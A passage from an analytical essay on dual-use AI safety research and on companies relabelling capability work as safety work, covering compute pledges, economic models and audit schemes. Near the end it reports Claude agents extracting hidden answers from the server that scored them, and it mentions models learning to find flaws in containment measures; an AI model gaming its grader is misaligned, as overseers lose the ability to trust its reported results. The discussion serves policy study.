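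*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a 2026 LessWrong post, offers a possible example of such a discovery. Researchers found that models solved more problems when the prompt included the words "let's think step by step". According to the post, this seemingly harmless way to get more careful answers helped inspire the reasoning models that companies later trained. Someone who replied at length considered this an exception. They had gathered from conversations with capability researchers that training a model on one kind of task seldom improves it much at others, unless the amount and variety of data are enormous.

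Founding companies may matter more than any technique. A commenter in another discussion argued that OpenAI and Anthropic produced a very large share of the past decade's progress, and that people from the safety community helped create both. If helping to found them counts as capability work, the community did far more of it than its size suggests. The reply was that safety researchers had this much influence when few others took human-level AI seriously, and that an additional safety researcher today has much less. Both points may be right, in which case the averages are more reliable for an ordinary project now than they were for OpenAI's safety team in 2019.

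A fair calculation also has to include the chance that safety research produces a rare breakthrough, but this only adds another tiny probability that nobody can estimate.

In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares objects to defending a project on the grounds that it advances alignment more than capabilities. He occasionally heard this defense, and he thought most of the projects it was used for did more harm than good. In his simplified example, making advanced AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that many people work on at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, a project that brings it two years closer leaves only 24 years, which is too little time for the 25-year pieces, even if the project completes the other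 900 person-years of research.

Soares expected work on concepts and theory to be slow in this way, as it was in the development of general relativity. Studying how existing models behave is easier to divide among many people. He therefore made an exception for some theoretical research, the kind his own institute was known for, provided that researchers did not publish large advances likely to hasten advanced AI. The person who made the A × B × C estimate disagreed that alignment depends on slow, sequential work while capability research does not, and thought Soares had given no real evidence for this difference. The example also measures thinking in human years. If AI systems could do good conceptual research, they might finish a 25-year piece much sooner, although people would still have to decide whether to trust the result.

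### What would a ban on side effects rule out?

Refusing every project that makes AI more capable would avoid the need for these estimates, but it would exclude a great deal of work because most research is dual-use, as Abram Demski argues in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025). Demski worries about "slop", AI output that looks plausible but is poor. In his own research, he still found AI useful only as a sounding board. Reducing slop would make a model a better assistant for alignment research and for nearly everything else. He compares humanity to a group whose members cannot leave and will probably share the same fate. Much information is good to share within such a group, though some could doom it.

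A ban on capability side effects can also favour the less useful of two projects. One critic of Hendrycks's approach compared a project that adds 1 unit to safety and nothing to capabilities with one that adds 10 to safety and 1 to capabilities. The first has the better ratio, but the critic preferred the second. The second does more net good if one unit of capabilities does less harm than 9 units of safety do good. Hendrycks and Woodside partly allow for this, saying that capability gains might become acceptable once safety research cannot progress without them.

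The hardest cases are projects that deliberately improve an ability because alignment research needs it. In 2026 Anthropic described tests of conceptual reasoning, including the kind philosophers do. One of them, ACCoRD, checks whether a model's answers to conceptual questions are consistent with one another. Another, DTBench, has 407 handwritten questions about decisions, such as how to act when someone can reliably predict what the model will do. A developer could use either test to train models to reason better about alignment, but those models might also reason better about AI research.

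*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* opposes such efforts. It argues that many of the same weaknesses hold AI back in both alignment and capability research, including poor judgement on messy questions and unreliability where answers can't be checked. It also responds to the defence, which its writer had heard only a few times, that such projects are unlikely to help companies make real progress. The writer thinks it is hard to believe at once that the targeted ability is easy to improve, that it overlaps with general capabilities, and that companies have already made all the easy gains in general capabilities.

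The respondent accepted all three claims and saw no conflict between them. A speaker of Ainu, a rare language, could make a model much better at debating ethics in Ainu but might be unable to improve its English debating much, even though the two skills overlap heavily. The respondent thought that training with automatic checks works well in mathematics and programming but poorly in philosophy, so other ways of teaching philosophy would do relatively little for AI research. This argument is reasonable for a collection of philosophical examples but weaker for a new training technique, which a company could apply to any subject.

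The respondent also warned that safety researchers might teach models skills that companies have no reason to train, such as finding flaws in the measures meant to contain them. General capability scores would not reveal this danger. Because nobody else is working on these skills, even a small project could advance them a lot, so it could pass the trendline test and still do serious harm.

### Four projects, four tests

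The table applies the tests to InstructGPT, Claude Mythos Preview, FiveThirtyNine and SWE-bench Verified, using the evidence from earlier sections.

| Project | Trendline | Counterfactual | Purpose | Relative scale | Biggest guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF (InstructGPT) | Depends on whether following instructions is a capability | Unclear | Passes | Passes on averages, may fail if it made ChatGPT possible | How soon others would have used RLHF |
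| Vulnerability finder (Mythos Preview) | Fails | Supports early access for defenders more than building the model | Fails | Unclear | How soon attackers would have a similar model |
| Forecasting bot (FiveThirtyNine) | No safety gain shown | Little effect either way | Passes | Unclear, since both effects are tiny | Whether anyone makes better decisions |
| Agent benchmark (SWE-bench Verified) | Does not apply | Probably passes | Passes | Passes unless it leads to much more training | How much training it inspired |

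Whether RLHF passes the trendline test depends on what counts as capability. If exam scores measure it, InstructGPT does well, because human feedback made GPT-3 more truthful without giving it much new knowledge. But Hendrycks and Woodside count helpfulness and following clear instructions as general capabilities, and RLHF improved both. They thought training on people's preferences often failed the test for this reason, and recommended teaching models ethical principles instead. The purpose test favours RLHF more clearly, since Christiano developed it to study a safety problem.

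The tests conflict most over Mythos Preview. It fails the trendline and purpose tests because its skill at finding flaws came from general coding ability. The counterfactual test is more favourable, but it mainly supports the separate decision to give defenders early access.

FiveThirtyNine raises few concerns about acceleration under any of the tests, but none of the tests shows that it made anyone safer. A funder that looked only for harmful side effects might approve many projects like this, which do little harm because they have little effect of any kind.

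SWE-bench Verified comes out best, but the benefit of any public benchmark depends on who uses it. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, a LessWrong post, raises this question about METR's graph of the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. Its writer could say from experience that the graph informs safety researchers' intuitions. If officials and company leaders do not act on such measurements, even a modest boost to training could outweigh the benefit of what the public learns.

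Researchers can measure the scores in the trendline test and count grants and salaries. They have to guess how long others would have taken to do the work, how harmful faster capabilities are relative to other harms, and how likely a pivotal discovery is. The verdict on RLHF depends on all three guesses, but they hardly affect the verdict on FiveThirtyNine, because a prompt for an existing model isn't a large contribution to capabilities under any plausible estimate.

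Funders could also price a project's expected harm instead of passing or failing the project. *Pricing externalities to balance public risks and benefits of research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposed this for risky science in general. Either an official risk assessment or compulsory liability insurance would put a figure on the expected harm to the public, and funders would add it to the project's cost. A $1 million project with an expected harm of $400,000 would be judged as if it cost $1.4 million. This lets a funder support a valuable project despite its side effects, and gives researchers a reason to reduce them. The method would be hard to apply to AI acceleration, because insurers have no record of past losses from which to calculate a premium, and an official assessor would need the same guesses as the other tests.

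### Funding and publication are separate decisions

It makes sense to apply a looser standard to funding a project than to publishing its results, as long as the team is really free to keep those results private. A funder can stop paying for a project that turns out badly, but nobody can take back a published idea. Researchers also know much more by the time of publication. They have results, so they can use the trendline test, and they may know whether rivals are close to the same discovery.

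The freedom not to publish is easiest to protect before a project starts, since a team with an impressive result has strong reasons to publish it. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* recommends that researchers on dual-use projects invite criticism before they start and write down how they will handle dangerous findings. It warns that even a vague description can let others reproduce a technique.

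Secrecy also has drawbacks. One researcher believed they knew several ways current AI could become dangerous, and had a plan for making each one safe. They could not explain the plans without describing the AI designs, so only a handful of people had examined them in detail. The researcher admitted that any conversation might expose a fatal flaw. Without more scrutiny, they could waste years on plans that don't work, or keep sound plans from people who could use them.

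Researchers can sometimes publish the safety finding and withhold the method that raises capabilities. For example, a team could report that a class of models deceives its users, without explaining how it made the models so capable. Withholding the method would not have worked for RLHF, because the method that made GPT-3 follow instructions was the safety result.

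## What happens when safety effort is rewarded by the amount reported?

A funder can use those tests to judge one project at a time. But governments and companies also make promises about total safety effort, such as a fifth of a company's computing power or a third of its research budget. A company that reports a large total may gain money, lighter regulation or a better reputation. It can raise the total by doing more safety work or by relabelling, which means moving existing work into the rewarded category without changing the work.

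### Why relabelling is tempting

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the underlying problem, which arises when an employer pays someone to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. The more the employer pays for the measured tasks, the less effort the worker puts into the others. For example, a school that pays teachers by test results may get higher scores but less curious students. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed salary works better than a bonus for some jobs.

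This problem is severe for people who pay for AI safety. They can see how a company describes its work, but rarely how much the work reduces the risk of a disaster. Companies can therefore get paid for describing their work as safety work.

A simple model shows what a bigger reward does. Suppose that each reported unit of safety work earns a company w. Adding e units of real work costs ce²/2, and relabelling m units of other work costs km²/2, which includes the risk of getting caught. The company does best with e = w/c and m = w/k, so the relabelled share of what it adds to its report is

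m / (e + m) = c / (c + k).

If real work is three times as costly as relabelling (c = 3k), three quarters of the reported increase is false. This share does not depend on the reward w, because doubling w doubles both the real work and the relabelling. An audit that made relabelling as costly as real work would reduce the false share to half. It would also halve the reported increase, although the company would be doing as much real safety work as before. A fall in reported safety effort after a strict audit may therefore reflect less relabelling, with no loss of real work.

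### Evidence from Chinese tax returns

Economists have measured relabelling in ordinary research and development (R&D). Zhao Chen and three colleagues (2021) studied a Chinese programme that cut the corporate tax rate from 25% to 15% for certified high-technology firms. To qualify, a firm had to spend more than a set share of its sales on R&D, 3% for large firms and up to 6% for small ones.

Such a threshold can make a small change in the accounts very valuable. For example, a firm with sales of 1 billion yuan and profits of 100 million might spend 25 million on R&D, or 2.5% of sales. If it reports another 5 million as R&D, it reaches 3% and saves about 10million in tax. It can either spend the 5 million on research or relabel 5 million of office costs that an official might accept as research.

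Firms did real R&D but also relabelled other expenses as R&D. Many reported R&D just above the threshold, and their other administrative expenses were suspiciously low. Relabelling would produce this pattern because Chinese firms recorded R&D under administrative expenses. Chen's team estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported R&D. The rest was real and made firms more productive, and the team judged that even modest benefits to other firms would justify the programme.

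The 24.2% figure does not predict how much relabelling AI companies would do. They have less motive to relabel, because they have no comparable tax cut. But relabelling is easier for them, because an experiment can often honestly be described as either safety or capability research, while few people would honestly call office rent research.

### Pledges of computing power and money

The best-known pledge of this kind is OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to give its team for aligning superintelligence 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team who said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that its total use never came close to 20%. An investigation by the New Yorker in 2026 put the figure at 1% to 2%,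 according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

Those percentages may be shares of different totals. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled by the time it disbanded the team in May 2024, the full amount promised would have equalled 10% of the new total, and a team with 1% to 2% would still have been far short. The promise also set no yearly amounts, so OpenAI could have provided most of the computing power later without breaking it. These accounts come from unnamed people, but the company could easily have answered them by publishing the team's usage.

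OpenAI doesn't seem to have relabelled anything to meet this pledge. It had named a particular team, whose members knew what they were getting. A promise to spend 20% on "safety" in general would have been easier to meet by relabelling other work.

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed a looser target in the journal Science, arguing that at least one third of AI R&D funding should go to safety and ethical use. How much a company would have to change to meet this target depends on what counts as safety work. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition, training a chatbot on human preferences counts, so a company could include the money it spends making its product pleasant to use.

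### What companies disclose in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how it divides its computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to follow such figures, along with how much AI research AI does and how well people oversee AI agents. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reported the company's argument that computing power is easier to verify than most other inputs to AI research.

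Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing power from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that this figure rests on best-effort labels for a single week. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said it plans and assesses its computing power as one pool, "rather than by individual workload", so it doesn't yet keep the accounts an auditor would need. Still, 6% is an unflattering figure for a company known for safety, and if Anthropic were freely relabelling capability work as safety work, it would probably have reported more.

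OpenAI said in August that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). With 20% added to a job, monitoring makes up a sixth of the total. If OpenAI counted this as safety effort, it would appear to devote far more to safety than Anthropic. But the two companies' percentages can't be compared, because OpenAI's covers checking what existing models do, not research on how to align later ones. For the same reason, it doesn't contradict the reports that OpenAI's alignment team was short of resources.

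Other measures of effort have similar problems. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) aims to measure the safety share of companies' research from their publications. Anthropic says it generally doesn't publish its capability research, so a count of its papers would overstate safety's share of its research. The foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) counts more than 33,000 serious software flaws that defenders found with Claude. It does not say how many have been repaired, although Anthropic had called repair the bottleneck.

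Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, agreeing to monitor their models' abilities and alignment and to let independent auditors assess their controls. Gan notes that the accord does not set an amount of computing power for safety research.

### Ten points under another label

Gan asks who should give up computing power if a regulator wants more of it spent on safety. In the reference case, Gan assumes a company uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Gan chose this split partly with Anthropic's figures in mind, but it gives safety about 9% of research computing power (5 out of 55), which is more than Anthropic's 6%.

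Now suppose that the company reports 15% for safety. It could have got there in three ways.

| What the company did | Reported as capability | Reported as safety | Reported as customers | Really used for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reference case) | 50% | 5% | 45% | 5% |
| Relabelled ten points of capability research | 40% | 15% | 45% | 5% |
| Moved ten points from capability research | 40% | 15% | 45% | 15% |
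| Moved ten points from customers | 50% | 15% | 35% | 15% |

Relabelling raises safety's reported share of research computing power from 9% to 27% without changing any experiments, and the published figures are identical to those of a company that really cut its capability research. By relabelling another 3.3 points, the company could report the one third that Bengio and colleagues asked for, at least as measured in computing power. Taking computing power from customers is harder to fake because it should show up in sales.

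In Gan's model, AI advances from automating programming to outdoing top experts in 18 months, and people lose control of it with a probability of 75%. Gan took that figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and does not present it as a forecast. If the company really raises safety's share to 14.8% at its customers' expense, the probability falls to about 58%. If it only changes the labels, the probability stays at 75%, but a regulator who trusts the report believes it has fallen.

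Outsiders might detect the deception by watching how fast the company's models improve, but it would be difficult. In the model, the pace of research depends on the square root of the computing power it uses. Cutting capability research from 50% to 40% would extend the 18 months by only about 1.3 months, which outsiders could hardly notice.

Gan's regulator can see how the company uses its computing power and can enforce the split, so the model leaves out relabelling. It does include honest safety research that also advances capabilities. The regulator chooses fixed shares of computing power before knowing how safety research works, and Gan compares the result with the best choice in hindsight. In the main case, uncertainty about the productivity of safety research raised catastrophe risk by at most 0.15 percentage points. When the research might also speed up capabilities, the increase was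 as much as 5.9 points. Under Gan's assumptions, a regulator would therefore gain more from learning which safety projects have capability side effects than from learning which are most productive.

### When safety money leaks into capabilities

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) centres its model on side effects of this kind. A Pigouvian tax charges people for the harm their activity does to others. Kapelko imagines an organisation that arranges deals between AI companies, for example to share data or computing power. These deals speed up AI, so the organisation charges a fee that covers the expected harm and spends the money on alignment research.

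Some of that money leaks into capabilities. If M(t) is the number of deals per unit of time and r the fee for each, the fund receives rM(t), and the two equations are

dλ/dt = α(1 − ρ)rM(t),

μ(t) = μ₀ + κρrM(t).

Here λ is the rate at which safety research makes AI safer, and μ is the rate at which the value of each company's AI grows. The constant α converts money into safety, and κ converts it into faster growth. ρ is the fraction of the fund's spending that leaks into capabilities, and μ₀ is the growth rate without any leak. If the fund spends $100 million a year and ρ is 0.2, $80 million advances safety and $20 million advances capabilities.

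Kapelko proves that, if ρ is low enough, the fund eventually ends the situation in which companies race to release AI even though they expect to lose by it. If safety research starts from nothing, the upper limit on how long this takes is proportional to 1/√(1 − ρ). Compared with no leak, a leak of one half (ρ = 1/2) raises that limit by 41%, and a leak of three quarters doubles it. Meanwhile, the leaked money brings dangerous AI closer, at a speed that depends on κ. If the leak is too large, arranging more deals doesn't help, because every deal does more for capabilities than for safety.

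The equations are a clear way to think about mixed funding, but Kapelko's definition of ρ does not fit them. The equations use ρ as the share of spending that goes into capabilities, while Kapelko defines it as the correlation between the funded work and general capability, taken from the benchmark study by Ren and colleagues. Ren's team found a correlation of 81.2% for TruthfulQA, so the equations would count 81.2% of the money spent on truthfulness as capabilities spending, even for a project that raised truthfulness and left every other ability unchanged. For resistance to flattery, the correlation was −66.8%, which would mean that 167% of the money reached safety. Kapelko prevents this result by limiting ρ to values between 0 and 1, but then the model cannot represent benchmarks with negative correlations.

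In the equations, safety gains accumulate in λ, while leaked money raises the growth rate μ only as long as the payments continue. But Conjecture and other critics of RLHF feared that one discovery could draw in new companies and speed up the field for years.

A funder could keep the equations and estimate ρ directly. It could pick funded projects at random and ask independent researchers to judge, from measurements taken before and after, how much of each project's effect was on capabilities. The answers would be rough, but they would be estimates of the right quantity.

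### Does apparent safety speed up deployment?

Safety research can also increase risk without making a model more capable. A company may hold back a model because it seems too dangerous or too unreliable to sell. If safety work makes the model seem acceptable, the company releases it sooner or to more people, exposing the public to whatever danger remains. Companies are likely to accept more risk than the public would, because much of the harm from a disaster would fall on others.

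Let R₀ be the risk from releasing the model without the safety work, R₁ the risk with it, and q the probability that the company would have released the model anyway. If the company certainly releases the improved model, the safety work reduces the expected risk only if

qR₀ > R₁.

Suppose the work cuts the risk from 3% to 2%. It does good if the company was more than two-thirds likely to release the model without the work, and harm if the chance was lower. If the work instead cuts the risk to 0.3%, that threshold falls to 10%.

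The reply is that this effect is small, because companies have rivals and will release a useful model with or without a safety researcher's help, so q is close to 1. For example, Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in 2023, and the chatbot went on to threaten users. The commenter on Altman's interview who defended RLHF made the related argument that giving up every safety method that makes AI more useful would cause only a small delay.

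That argument was more convincing in 2023 than it is now. Gan reports that Anthropic says in its share sale document that it has delayed releases and limited early access to models so that safety measures could keep pace. OpenAI released a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses to write working exploits. If companies wait for safeguards before releasing models, better safeguards lead to earlier releases. This is harmless when the safeguards work as well as the company believes, and most such releases probably do more good than harm.

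The effect is most worrying when a method fixes visible failures but leaves rarer, worse ones in place. If failures get gradually worse as models improve, early failures give the company warning, and each safety improvement removes some harm. But if a model behaves well until it is powerful enough to do something terrible, fixing its small faults may remove the only warning. Capability work relabelled as safety work is worse still. It can encourage a release without reducing the risk (R₁ = R₀), so it can only raise the expected risk or leave it unchanged.

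### Is the companies' safety talk self-serving?

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon endorsed the idea, and a dispute began about their motives.

Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, considered Amodei's proposals relatively weak and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models. He noted that Chinese companies were offering similar abilities for much less money. He also quoted the venture capitalist Roger McNamee, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were in "panic mode" just before their planned share sales and wanted the government to ban competing open-source products in the name of safety.

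Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, called stories of such a plot clearly false. He argued that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Hinton left Google to warn people, and other researchers gave up shares worth millions when they quit. Alexander also pointed out that the companies' leaders had the same fears before they had companies to protect. Amodei was debating the danger from superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology, and was worried about an arms race in 2017.

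Alexander is right that the companies did not invent the danger to sell shares. McNamee was guessing at motives. According to Legum, Amodei asked for outside evaluators, common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, but not for a ban on open models. Legum also reports that Altman had just called off OpenAI's share sale for the year, citing safety, which would be odd if the warnings were meant to sell shares.

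But someone can be sincerely afraid and still choose convenient remedies, and Legum's complaint about Anthropic's conduct doesn't depend on a plot. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's data ran from mid-August to late October, too short a period to show the effect of a change of course in September. Amodei had also asked for a coordinated slowdown, and he could reasonably refuse to slow down alone. His sincerity will be easier to judge from the rules Anthropic supports. Support for a limit on every company's capability research would be better evidence of it than support for a rule that mainly burdened open-source developers, because the limit would restrict Anthropic far more.

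### Definitions, audits and payment for results

Companies can most easily relabel capability work as safety work when each decides for itself what counts as safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a strict published definition, which counts computing power as "capabilities" if the work it supports has any positive effect on capabilities, even if that work also improves safety. A company could then no longer count a mixed project as safety work by stressing its safety benefits.

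Under this definition, RLHF would count as capability work, and so would much research on weak-to-strong supervision. If companies earned credit only for the remaining work, they would have a reason to prefer harmless projects to useful ones. The definition suits Dean and Larsen because they mainly want to verify a slowdown in capability research. Someone who wanted to encourage safety research could ask companies to report mixed work in a separate column.

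Dean and Larsen would have companies log every job on their chips, sort the jobs with the help of AI and human reviewers, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. Each disclosure would describe about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to their computing power. If a fraction f of that computing power is mislabelled, and a reader can recognise a mislabelled project from its description with probability d, the chance of catching at least one is

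1 − (1 − fd)³⁰.

At the 24.2% rate found in China, the chance of detecting mislabelling is more than 99.9% if the project descriptions are perfectly clear. It falls to 52% if a reader would recognise only one mislabelled project in ten. The sample is large enough, so the scheme depends mostly on how candid the descriptions are.

A third party would then audit the disclosure, and misreporting would carry legal liability, for example through the company's financial statements. Dean and Larsen warn that a company could still misclassify work unintentionally, or use outside computing power that isn't logged. They believe stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That is accurate enough to tell whether capability research has fallen from 66% to 20% of the total, as in their example. But research without capability effects takes only 4% in the same example, so if the error is six percentage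 points of all computing power, auditors could not confirm that the company does any such research.

Audits also depend on what auditors may see and publish. METR had about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's data and interviewed its staff. It accepts donations but no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it did this to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That may well be true, and it is a safety reason, but readers cannot check it. METR was at least able to state its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts. Auditors of safety spending would need the same right, and preferably a second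 auditor could see the uncut version.

Definitions and audits can establish how much safety work a company does, but not whether that work helps. If funders paid for results instead, a company would, in principle, gain nothing by calling ordinary research safety work. A funder could pay for each serious flaw that maintainers have repaired, or for a lower rate of harmful answers on a test the company has never seen, provided that general ability stays the same.

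Paying for results works only where someone can measure them, and even then people will exploit the measure. Claude agents that Anthropic had set to work on a safety problem extracted hidden answers from the server that scored them. For the worst dangers, there may be no result to pay for until it is too late. Holmström and Milgrom's argument implies that large bonuses for measurable safety would draw researchers away from the questions that are hardest to measure, such as whether a model would act against its users if it had the chance. Fixed grants, with reviewers who read the work itself, are better for that research. Researchers on fixed grants can still relabel capability work as safety work, but they have less to gain from it because their grant stays the same.

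In simulations of the Chinese programme by Chen's team, a tax cut for firms that passed a threshold was more effective than a credit for every yuan of reported R&D when relabelling was common. A regulator could similarly give a benefit, such as faster approval of new data centres, only to companies whose audited safety research exceeds a set share. Auditors could then concentrate on companies just above the threshold, which are the most likely to have qualified through relabelling.
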